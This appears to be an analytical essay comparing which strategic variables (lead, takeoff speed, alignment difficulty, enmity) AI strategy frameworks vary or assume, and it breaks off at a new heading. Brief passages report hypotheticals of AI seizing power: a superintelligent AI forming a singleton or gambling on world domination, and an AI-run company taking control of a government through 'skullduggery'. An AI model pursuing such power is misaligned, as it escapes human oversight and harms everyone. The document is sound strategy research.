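# Which strategic variables published AI strategy frameworks include or omit

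## What is a strategic variable, and when does a framework leave one out?

AI strategy is the study of what governments, companies and other actors should do about AI systems that may come to match or exceed human abilities. Some writers in the field want a particular country or company to build such systems first. Others want rivals to develop them under shared rules, to pause, or to deter one another from trying for dominance. Each recommendation is sound only under certain conditions, and writers do not always state them.

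Suppose two advisers to a government agree that its AI projects are six months ahead of the nearest rival, but one wants to keep racing and the other wants to open negotiations at once. Their disagreement may come down to how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which neither has mentioned. If it takes three months, the leader finishes that transition before the rival begins it, and a government that trusts its own engineers has a reason to keep going. If it takes five years, the rival begins when only a tenth of the leader's transition time has passed, and the six-month lead may be more useful as a bargaining position than as a head start.

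The length of that passage is a strategic variable, meaning a feature of the world whose value changes which AI strategy is advisable. Some authors call this a "strategic parameter". In *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas defines strategic parameters as the facts about the world that largely determine what kind of governance problem advanced AI poses. He argues that they determine which interventions are appropriate, viable or beneficial, and that different views of them underlie the different approaches people defend.

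Maas divides the parameters into three groups:

- Technical parameters describe the technology: when advanced AI will arrive, how abruptly it will improve, how it might cause harm and how hard it will be to make safe.
- Deployment parameters describe who will build and use it: how many developers there are and where, who controls the chips and the talent, and how cautious the developers are likely to be.
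- Governance parameters describe the conditions for intervening: what the public and policymakers believe about AI, which laws already apply, what stands in the way of new ones, and how AI itself will change tools such as arms-control monitoring.

Maas had applied the idea a year earlier in *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance* (2022), which sets out 15 outlooks that differ in their assumptions about these parameters.

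His groups include background facts, such as the size of the AI research field, that don't necessarily change anyone's advice. Comparing frameworks requires a stricter test. A variable should count only if some plausible change in its value would make a different strategy better.

### Variables, assumptions, outcomes and levers

A long-range planning method from RAND, the American research institute, helps distinguish a variable from things that resemble it. RAND's 2003 study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* sorted the elements of a policy problem into uncertainties that decision-makers don't control, levers (the actions they can take), relationships that connect actions to results, and measures for ranking the results. The study tested the method on the problem of how to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over a century. The project team read the literature of the rival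 camps and extracted the assumptions, some unstated, that supported each camp's proposals. Much of the dispute between those who saw hard limits to growth and those who saw none depended on whether innovation would cut pollution per unit of output faster than output grew. A dispute about AI strategy can be analyzed the same way.

These categories can overlap, however, even in RAND's own example. The rate at which innovation cuts pollution is an uncertainty, yet the only lever in the first version of the analysis, a pollution tax, works by raising that rate. The same overlap occurs in AI strategy. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014, argued that strategists should not simply take a fast transition to superhuman AI as given, because present decisions may affect how likely it is. Maas likewise defines a lever as a tool that can shape the outcome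 of AI development, other actors' choices, or the strategic parameters themselves. So a strategic variable can be something that actors are able to influence. It is the condition on which the advice depends, and a lever is something an actor does about that condition.

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, can appear in any of these roles. Maas lists the geographic distribution of computing power among the deployment parameters, where it is a variable because a leader whose rival owns as many chips may not stay ahead for long. He also lists trends in compute among the inputs to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and a forecaster who takes continued growth in compute for granted is making an assumption. Operating licenses, performance caps built into chips and on-chip shutdown mechanisms are levers. Compute can also be an outcome. *Analysis of Global AI Governance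 Strategies*, which compares three broad plans for governing AI, warns that if hardware kept improving during a moratorium on frontier research, the world would accumulate faster chips and AI might leap ahead once the restrictions lifted. A strategy paper can therefore mention compute many times without its advice depending on who has the chips.

Whether something is a variable or an assumption depends on how a text treats it. Lead, for example, becomes an assumption when an author fixes it at one value and builds on that value. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), calls an assumption load-bearing if the success of a plan rests heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. He worries most about unstated assumptions that are both. One of his cases involves lead, the kind of variable at issue in AI strategy, and shows that an assumption can be true and still worth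 stating. In 1987 he and his colleagues found that a proposed American military doctrine depended on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. Dewar thought the assumption reasonable at the time, and it later became more secure. The planners still changed the doctrine to address the importance of maintaining the lead.

Authors sometimes list outcomes alongside the conditions that produce them, which causes a different confusion. Decisive strategic advantage is the main example. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a companion to Maas's review, gives the usual definition: a position of superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". In AI strategy, that superiority is a lead in technology and other resources. Whether anyone could gain such a position depends on several other variables, so it is mostly a result to explain.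 It becomes an assumption when an author takes for granted that it is attainable and advises a government to reach it first.

### Lead, takeoff speed and offense–defense balance

Three of those other variables often serve as a short description of the strategic situation.

Lead is how far the front-running AI project is ahead of the next, measured in time or in capability. A six-month lead may mean a small gap in capability when progress is slow and a large one when it is fast.

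Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades. Their note is an early, clear example of advice that changes with a strategic variable. In a slow takeoff, they argued, safety researchers would know what kind of system they faced, and public concern might bring in hundreds of times more safety work than had been done before. They concluded that anyone able to influence events should push toward a slow takeoff, but that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one, because so little other work would get done in that case that each contribution would count for more.

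Offense–defense balance is whether a technology makes attack or protection easier when both sides have it. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* suggests that attack may be easier, because protection often requires a whole society to adopt measures such as better cybersecurity, while an attack needs one actor with mature technology.

These three are most likely grouped because together they make up most of an argument about dominance. Lead is the size of the gap in months. Takeoff speed determines how much capability the leader gains in those months and whether the follower has time to respond. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observed that a slow takeoff could let competitors bring their own systems up to standard. Offense–defense balance affects what the gap means for the side that is behind. If protection is easier, a follower may be safe once it comes close, and even a long lead may not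 bring domination. If attack is easier, catching up does not make either side safe, and the leader is tempted to act before the follower catches up.

This argument leaves out at least two variables that can reverse its conclusion. Timelines are how long it will be until AI of a stated level exists. The level matters because different authors may have different systems in mind. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, for example, counts the time until AI can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* starts from the premise that different strategies make sense on short and long timelines. Longer timelines, for instance, give more time to gather resources and improve understanding before the critical period.

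Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make powerful AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Opinions vary widely. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* describes a scale of difficulty. At the easy end, current techniques keep working up to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). At the hard end, every system built with today's general method of deep learning acquires power-seeking goals once it is capable enough, whatever precautions its developers take. The two advisers could agree about lead, takeoff speed and offense–defense balance but still disagree about alignment difficulty, which matters because it makes no difference who finishes the system first if nobody can control it.

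A framework loses little by omitting a variable that is closely correlated with one it includes. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* holds that takeoff speed correlates with timelines, since a later arrival implies more gradual progress from present abilities, and that harder alignment tilts the offense–defense balance toward attack. But the correlation between takeoff speed and timelines does not look strong enough for a framework to vary only timelines. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, attributes to OpenAI a strategy that relies on AI arriving soon and then improving slowly, a combination that the correlation makes unusual. A framework that merged the two variables could not describe that strategy.

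### Four marks

Four marks record how a framework treats a variable, each with its own test.

- **Varied:** does the text give different advice, or describe a different outcome, for different values of the variable?
- **Assumed:** does the text take one value as given, and would the advice change if that value were wrong?
- **Mentioned:** does the text name the variable in a passage that a reader could delete without affecting the advice or the outcome?
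- **Absent:** does the whole document, under any wording, contain no reference to the variable?

The test for "assumed" comes from military planning. An explainer also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* reports that Dewar and colleagues originally called an assumption important if negating it would significantly change the plan.

Here is an invented paragraph of strategy writing:

> The country's laboratories are a year ahead of their nearest rival. If takeoff lasts several years, the government should use that lead to negotiate limits on both sides. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, it should build first. Attack will be easier than defense, so coming second is unacceptable. Export controls on chips can help. Researchers still disagree about how hard alignment will be.

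Takeoff speed is marked "varied" because the recommendation changes with it. Lead is marked "assumed" because the author sets it at a year, and if it were really three days, a government told to build first could easily come second. Offense–defense balance is also "assumed", since reversing it would remove the reason for calling second place unacceptable. Alignment is only "mentioned" because the advice would be the same without the sentence about it, although a reader who took that sentence seriously might well reject the advice to build first. Export controls are a lever and get no mark.

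The paragraph proposes limits on both sides but doesn't mention verification capacity, the ability of each party to check that the other keeps the agreement. It also relies on a one-year lead without addressing whether the rival could steal the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and so quickly erase that lead. Both variables are absent. The advice does depend on limits that each side can check and weights that aren't stolen, and Dewar would rightly call these implicit assumptions. But a variable counts as "assumed" only if some words in the text reveal its value. Otherwise a reader could credit an author with any number of unstated beliefs. A framework leaves out a strategic variable, then, when its advice would change with the variable and nothing in the document refers to it.

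A framework is not defective for openly holding some things fixed, because no analysis can vary everything at once. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* varies timelines and alignment difficulty, and it lists several assumptions that it holds fixed, including that good-faith engagement with China and other major AI-developing nations is possible. Readers who doubt that assumption can see where they disagree with the paper.

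### The documents compared and the limits of comparing them

The comparison covers five families of published work. The first is analyses of strategic advantage, chiefly Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The second combines governance research agendas, including Maas's review, with papers that compare rival strategies, such as *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*. The third is national-security essays that favor a race, represented by Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), and the fourth is scenario forecasts, represented by *AI 2027* (2025). The fifth is a single proposal, the 2025 deterrence strategy of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. These works were chosen to include at least one developed statement of each main recommendation (race, cooperate, pause, deter) and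 to start early enough to show changes in the set of variables. The sample is not random, so counts across it don't measure how common a view is among experts.

These documents also have different purposes, so some marks would be unfair if read as grades. A research agenda lists questions for other people to answer and may not recommend a strategy, so "mentioned" is often the highest mark it could get. A scenario forecast follows one or two courses of events in detail and can vary an outcome without giving advice, so the test for "varied" accepts a change in either outcome or advice. A missing condition is hardest to justify in an essay that urges a government to act, because somebody might follow it.

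Deciding whether a framework includes a variable takes judgment, partly because authors use different words for the same variable and the same words for different ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure takeoff from near-human ability, while *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* also allows a definition that starts when AI cannot yet automate much of the economy, so the same takeoff may be fast on one definition and slow on the other. Whether a variable counts as "assumed" or only "mentioned" depends on how much the argument relies on a passing remark about it, and two careful readers could classify the same remark differently.

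It is often hard to tell why a framework omits a variable. The author may have considered it settled, left it to another specialty, or run out of space, or nobody may have been discussing it yet. Maas estimates that his own review captures at best about 70 percent of the work on many of its questions, and he warns that where he lists an item without sources, he may have missed them.

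## Which variables did the first analyses of strategic advantage use?

Until 2014, most writing on the long-term risks of AI appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books, according to Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made a single, much fuller argument about how machines might surpass people, who would control them and how to prepare. In its strategic chapters, Bostrom considers whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. His answer depends mostly on takeoff speed and the project's lead over its rivals. A short mathematical paper he co-wrote the year before includes another variable, how much the rivals mind losing to each other.

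### What determines takeoff speed

In chapter 4, Bostrom breaks takeoff speed down into two further quantities:

> Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" because nobody has specified how to measure any of its three terms. It still distinguishes two ways a takeoff could be fast. People or machines could put in much more skilled effort, or the system could become easier to improve.

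Simple cases show why recalcitrance matters. While human researchers do all the work, their effort doesn't depend on the system's intelligence. If effort and recalcitrance both stay constant, the system improves by the same amount every year. Beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system supplies most of the effort, so effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then doubles at regular intervals. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and the system again improves by the same amount every year. Automated AI research therefore produces an explosion only if the remaining improvements don't get harder too quickly.

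Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low for AI at the critical moment. It looked high for other routes to greater intelligence, because better diet and education bring diminishing returns and genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up. An AI system could improve through better algorithms, more hardware or more knowledge. In one of his examples, a system with a ten-year-old's reading comprehension masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks because it reads at machine speed. He concluded that any takeoff would probably be explosive, although he did not rule out a slow one.

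Readers challenged this conclusion at the time. In an online reading group on the book, commenters on *Superintelligence 6* objected that some of the examples depend on developers leaving easy gains untouched until a system reaches human level. One asked why a machine able to read that fast would not have read most of the internet while still learning to read. The objection looks right at least about knowledge, since developers now train language models on much of the internet from the start. Brundage collects other doubts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might run into a wall of growing complexity, which in Bostrom's terms means recalcitrance would rise steeply. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it progress faster, and funding is a rough measure of optimization power. These critics disagree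 with Bostrom about how fast a takeoff would be, but they do not dispute that its speed matters.

### When a head start becomes decisive

*Superintelligence 6* summarizes Bostrom's three takeoff speeds: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call a three-month takeoff fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate. The speed affects what other people can do. In a fast takeoff nobody has time to react meaningfully, so outsiders must intervene before it starts. A moderate takeoff leaves time for protests, new laws and competition for position, and Bostrom thought such upheaval might either prevent a sensible response or permit a more radical one than calmer times would allow.

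Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leader and its followers. According to Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom found that the leader in some historical technology races was a few months to a few years ahead. A gap of that size would almost always outlast a takeoff of days, but not one of decades.

Suppose one project's capability doubles ten times during a takeoff, about a thousandfold increase, and a second project follows the same path six months later.

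If the takeoff lasts four months, the leader finishes two months before the follower starts. The leader is then about a thousand times as capable as the follower.

If the takeoff lasts 20 months and capability doubles every two months, the follower is 14 months into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. The follower's capability has then doubled seven times and the leader's ten times, so the leader is only eight times as capable.

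Bostrom pointed out that a takeoff may accelerate, which would make the second case less safe for the follower than it looks. Suppose the takeoff still lasts 20 months, but the first five doublings take three months each and the last five take one month each. When the leader finishes, the follower is again 14 months in and has not yet completed its fifth doubling, so the leader is about 40 times as capable. A lead shorter than the takeoff can therefore still mean a very large gap in capability, and a strategist needs to know how the takeoff's pace changes as well as how long it lasts.

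The gap can also change over time. The influences Bostrom lists include how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulate the winner or seize its gains, and how easy it is to keep a large lead.

Even a project with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. Bostrom therefore asks separately whether the leader would form a singleton, his term for a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. He thought a superintelligent AI more likely to do so than a human group with the same advantage, partly because the AI might be less averse to risk. A commenter on Grace's summary suggested that the US government just after 1945 would probably have declined an even chance of world dominance or destruction, whereas an AI with no aversion to risk might have accepted it. The outcome of a given lead therefore depends on who holds it and what they want.

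### Monitoring and collaboration

The size of the winning project matters in Bostrom's analysis because it affects who could notice the project and intervene. He expects the project to be large if the route to superintelligence isn't AI, but a small team might finish the work on AI if most of the necessary insights are already public. States could easily monitor a very large project and might take it over or shut it down. They would have trouble finding a small project that its founders had kept secret from the outset, and they might not be looking, especially if firms and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous. Bostrom also distinguishes the people who work on a project from those who control it, since a handful of people may control a project with thousands of staff.

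A commenter on Grace's summary concluded from this that a government worried about secret teams has a reason to enter the race itself, because it can take over the most successful projects more easily than it can ban every small one. The commenter also thought international AI projects would be vulnerable to defection. A country that leaves a joint nuclear program still has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, but one that leaves a joint AI project may only need to steal some thumb drives.

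In Chapter 14, Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce existential risk. Brundage found this hard to disagree with but complained that the book gives little guidance on which technologies belong in which group. Bostrom says more about collaboration. *Superintelligence 28*, a later installment of the reading group, lists the benefits he expected if rivals worked together: they would take more care over safety and share ideas about it, progress would slow enough to allow considered responses, conflict would do less damage, and more people would share in the gains. He wanted collaboration to start early, while nobody knew who stood to gain most. As a first step, he proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in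 the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

However, if the first project to finish is likely to become a singleton anyway, rivals who refuse to collaborate before the transition may still end up in a highly unified world after it, although one that the winner designed.

In his comments in *Superintelligence 28*, Brundage argued that many of Bostrom's proposals for collaboration depend on recalcitrance being low. A secretive international project, almost completely isolated from the world, might make sense if AI could leap ahead suddenly, but much less if building it is "a long and incremental slog". If Brundage is right, Bostrom varies takeoff speed in chapter 4 but assumes a fast takeoff in his advice in chapter 14, which affects how to mark the book for that variable.

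### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small game-theoretic model of the conflict between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

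A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. A larger μ makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking, because a team can gain at most one point in the race by abandoning safety. Reducing safety therefore rarely changes the winner when μ is large but often does when μ is small.

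The authors solve the model for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D. It would go no lower than necessary, so winning would be worth about s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

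> s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, or equivalently s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. This matches the paper's result.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With enmity at 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance is 60 percent. With enmity at 0.2, it chooses complete safety. In the middle case, the follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which has an expected value of about 0.2. Holding back has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2.

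An adviser who knows only that the lead is 0.2 can't say whether the leader should stay in the race or try to leave it. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can win without taking any risk, but if it is 1, winning will probably be a catastrophe for the winner as well. Because only the ratio of lead to enmity (D/e) matters, halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A policy that extends the lead can reduce safety if it makes the rival more hostile. If sabotaging the rival's research raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.25 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.33.

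D measures the lead in capability by how much safety a follower would have to give up to catch up, whereas Bostrom measures the gap in months. The model doesn't include takeoff speed, which is needed to convert between the two, so combining the analyses would require lead, takeoff speed and enmity.

### More rivals and more information

The paper also gives formulas for the average risk when capabilities are random. Setting enmity at 1 and μ at 2 produces these chances of disaster:

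| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When every team's capability is public, the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability in a race of five than in a race of two, so the leader has less room to take safety precautions without losing its lead. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety in those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

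The authors were surprised to find that a team always chooses at least as much safety on average when it knows nobody's capability, including its own, as when it knows only its own or everyone's. Either of the last two cases can be the riskier one. With two teams, and enmity and μ both at 0.2, the risk is 89 percent when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they know everyone's.

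Armstrong and colleagues thought that outsiders could do little about μ beyond steering research toward approaches that don't reward risk-taking. They saw more scope for reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also noticed that two of their suggestions conflict, because keeping capabilities secret can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. This conflict is serious for arms control, because inspections that reveal each side's progress to the other would often raise the risk in this model, unless they also helped the teams agree not to race. The paper mentions such agreements, but its formulas describe only teams that choose separately.

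The results also depend on a tradeoff between safety and capability. In *Superintelligence 28*, Brundage questioned whether this tradeoff exists. Customers may reward careful firms, and systems that work closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. Where that is true, a team gains less by skimping on safety, and a close race is less dangerous than the formulas imply.

### Can a slow takeoff still give one project a decisive advantage?

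Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and gap suggests that a slow takeoff keeps rivals level. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further in a guest contribution to Grace's 2014 summary, arguing that technological leads seldom bring domination. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. The group usually sells or leases the technology, which is worth more when more people use it, so the advantage spreads. In wartime, selling might strengthen an enemy, but allies then pool their technology until only a handful of factions remain. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, similarly doubted that one project would outpace everyone else, because he saw intelligence as a collection of many mental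 modules with no single place to improve them all.

Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, as Bostrom's argument requires. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. He added in the comments that after a thousandfold increase the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. By that standard, even the four-month takeoff in the example above would not be enough for a project of that size. Another commenter replied that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can steal from it or overpower a small but crucial part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing the world's resources. He accepted, though, that a very fast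 change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that even a soft takeoff, something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, could lead to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He restated the argument and then retracted part of it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He thought that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to take over the world. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, about four months. Technology companies often have leads of that length. He also expected a company to keep its secrets more easily than an industrial economy could, since it would have fewer people to watch and would need to keep the secrets for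 only a few years.

He later identified the mistake of treating a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains access to 30 new ideas a year, it is three years behind. If progress becomes ten times faster and the rival gains 300 a year, the same 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas. If 90 percent of its new ideas came from public research that its rival could also use, the leader would have great difficulty accumulating that many.

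With this correction, faster progress may make no difference. The leader has a tenth of the lead it needs both before the speed-up, when it needs 30 years and has three, and afterwards, when it needs three years and has 0.3. A commenter on the review suggested that whether the leader can gain a decisive advantage might depend on its lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo conceded that there was probably a better way to build the model.

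Strategic advantage depends on how much of the world's progress the leader produces and keeps to itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain that advantage. In his model, the leader can use every idea its rivals publish, so a coalition of followers closes the gap faster only if its members share discoveries with each other and keep them from the leader. Christiano's argument that trade spreads technology doesn't show that they would do both.

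By the end, the two disagreed less about takeoff speed than about who the leader would be. The review quotes Christiano as accepting that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a smaller body, such as a company, could do it. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery". He usually imagined that the company would already be run by its AI systems.

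### How these works treat each variable

The table applies the four marks to the book, the race model and Kokotajlo's review.

| Variable | *Superintelligence* | *Racing to the Precipice* | Kokotajlo's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | varied | varied | varied |
| Takeoff speed | varied | assumed | varied |
| Number of rivals, or their share of progress | varied | varied | varied |
| Observability | varied | varied | mentioned |
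| Spread of ideas by trade, leaks or theft | varied | mentioned | varied |
| Alignment difficulty | assumed | assumed | mentioned |
| Leader's aims | varied | assumed | mentioned |
| Timelines | mentioned | absent | absent |

Some of these marks are debatable. Bostrom says in his preface that his argument doesn't require a breakthrough to be near, and in chapter 4 he sets aside how hard it is to reach human level and concentrates on what follows, so timelines count as "mentioned" in the main argument. But chapter 14 has sections on rates of change and the effects of hardware progress, and a reader who took them as advice about when AI should arrive could reasonably mark the variable "varied".

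Alignment difficulty is "assumed" in the book, even though Bostrom argues at length that the control problem is hard. His strategic advice relies on that difficulty and on humanity having only one chance to solve the problem. The race model assumes, more optimistically, that a team that takes full precautions always succeeds. Changing the weight of skill relative to risk-taking changes how much a team loses by being careful, but no setting of the model represents a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

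The race model also varies enmity, which Kokotajlo's review does not mention. Neither work mentions verification capacity or the offense–defense balance. Omitting the offense–defense balance matters more for Kokotajlo, because his argument relies on a 30-year technology lead being enough to take over the world.

The three works treat the leader's aims differently. Bostrom asks whether the winner would use its advantage. Kokotajlo says in passing that the winner might be too cautious or too ethical to try to use it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team has the same enmity toward every other, and a successful AI is worth 1 to whichever team builds it. The model measures the risk of an accident during the race, so a safe win by a would-be dictator counts as a success.

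## What did AI governance research agendas add?

Bostrom and his co-authors concentrated on the projects that might build powerful AI first. Four years after *Superintelligence*, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out a research agenda on the governments, companies and publics around those projects. Dafoe grouped his questions into three clusters and compared them to parts of the problem of building a city. The technical landscape corresponds to facts like the price and strength of steel, AI politics to the conflicting aims of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan they might all accept.

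| Cluster | Variables it introduces |
|---|---|
| Technical landscape | Whether abilities arrive together or in sequence; unused stocks of computing power, data or ideas; who holds those inputs; offense–defense balance; the advantage of moving first; the cost of safety; whether outsiders can tell that a system is safe |
| AI politics | Form of government; public opinion; state control of AI companies; openness of research; lead; alliances; trust between rivals; ease of checking an agreement; rewards for breaking it |
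| Ideal governance | What different groups want from AI; how much central control safety requires; whether institutions can resist capture; whether powerful actors would trust them |

Dafoe warns that his agenda is "neither parsimonious nor comprehensive". It can overwhelm readers with questions, yet some of its sentences summarize a large body of thought. A brief mention is therefore poor evidence that he thought a variable unimportant.

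### Sudden progress and the cost of safety

Takeoff speed, as Bostrom described it, does not specify how many abilities improve together. Dafoe says that if nearly all the important ones arrive at once, much of the research into their order would be unproductive. If they arrive separately, the order could matter a great deal. For example, AI that gives leaders wise advice might come before or after AI that makes a decisive cyberattack possible.

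He also describes a kind of sudden progress that doesn't require AI to improve itself. Technologies often need several inputs at once, and the scarcest one holds back the rest. In its simplest form,

> progress = min(X, Y, Z)

where X, Y and Z might be ideas, computing power and data. If X is 0 and the others are 1, progress is 0. A breakthrough that raises X to 1 raises progress to 1 as well. Dafoe calls a plentiful input that is waiting for a scarce one an overhang.

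An overhang can shrink a large lead. Suppose each side is only as advanced as its scarcest input allows. The leader has 9 units of computing power, 9 of data and 2 of ideas, while its rival has 8, 8 and 1, so the leader is twice as advanced. Then somebody publishes a breakthrough that gives both of them 9 units of ideas. The leader rises to 9 and the rival to 8, which leaves the leader only an eighth ahead. A government that judged its lead by comparing current systems would not have predicted this.

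Dafoe expresses alignment difficulty as the cost of preventing catastrophe relative to the cost of developing the system. This is perhaps 1 to 10 percent on the easy view, 10 to 100 percent on the medium view, and more than 100 percent on the hard view. The cost may be in time, so a strategist can compare it with the leading developer's lead. If a system takes two years to build and safety adds 25 percent to that time, a six-month lead just covers the delay. If safety adds 100 percent, the leader needs to be two years ahead.

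People who agree that making AI safe requires a moderate sacrifice may still disagree about whether developers will make it. Dafoe describes four views. Developers may already have good reasons to make it, just as companies don't want to build bridges that fall down. They may acquire those reasons after accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation. Humanity may muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. Or profit, rivalry and overconfidence may stop developers from taking the time they need. Dafoe points out that the second view assumes recoverable accidents will happen before an unrecoverable one.

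### Public opinion

In the politics cluster, Dafoe gives an example of a public forcing a strategy on a reluctant government. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies were well aware of Soviet progress. The Eisenhower administration didn't want a space race and tried to persuade people that the launch was not significant. Within months the United States had reoriented its technology policy anyway and created the research agency now called DARPA.

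Public alarm can lead to restrictions on a technology, and Dafoe cites bans on nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. But a frightening AI incident could lead to a race instead of support for a pause, so strategists need to know which way public opinion would turn as well as how strong it would be. Dafoe recommends scenario-based surveys and studies of groups that have already experienced job losses or new forms of surveillance.

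Surveillance could strengthen authoritarian governments, but he thought it might also let states verify one another's compliance with an AI agreement.

### Race dynamics and ways out of a race

Dafoe defines a technology race by its large gains from relative advantage. Competitors sacrifice safety, transparency or democracy to improve their chances of getting ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead generally means less safety. Dafoe calls this plausible and important but asks whether it is robust. He cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. If AI followed that pattern, a longer lead might not give the leader much room for caution.

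Other questions concern how confident an AI leader can be about its rivals' performance, whether it could keep its lead by closing off its research, and which states might form alliances. Dafoe writes that if a race is likely, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, AI leaders should arguably prevent their capabilities from spreading.

He conjectures that countries are more likely to cooperate on AI when:

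- they see a lot to gain from an agreement, or a lot to lose without one;
- they already trust each other;
- they agree on what compliance would look like;
- they can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly;
- they would suffer little if another party cheated, for example because cheating takes a long time to pay off or because defense is easier than attack;
- they have little incentive to cheat in the first place.

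Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other fields on the last four. He was more hopeful about the first, provided that rivals came to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk, and about the second, because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative compared with those in other arms races. He made that judgment in 2018, so anyone using the list today would have to reassess it.

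Dafoe describes four options for an international institution, each stronger than the last. The first would set safety standards. The second would also rule on violations and authorize sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does. The third would enforce the rules itself. The fourth would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology, an idea Dafoe takes from early proposals for controlling nuclear materials. He calls the first option "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". The stronger ones depend on whether great powers would give up enough authority, and on whether anyone can design an institution that won't become totalitarian.

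That second concern leads into ideal governance, which Dafoe considers the least developed cluster. It consists more of goals than of conditions, but how much central control safety requires is a strategic variable. Several cooperating powers might be able to keep AI safe, or the world might need one authority that can shut down any project. The more central control safety requires, the more autonomy people have to give up for it.

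### Does an agenda say what to do?

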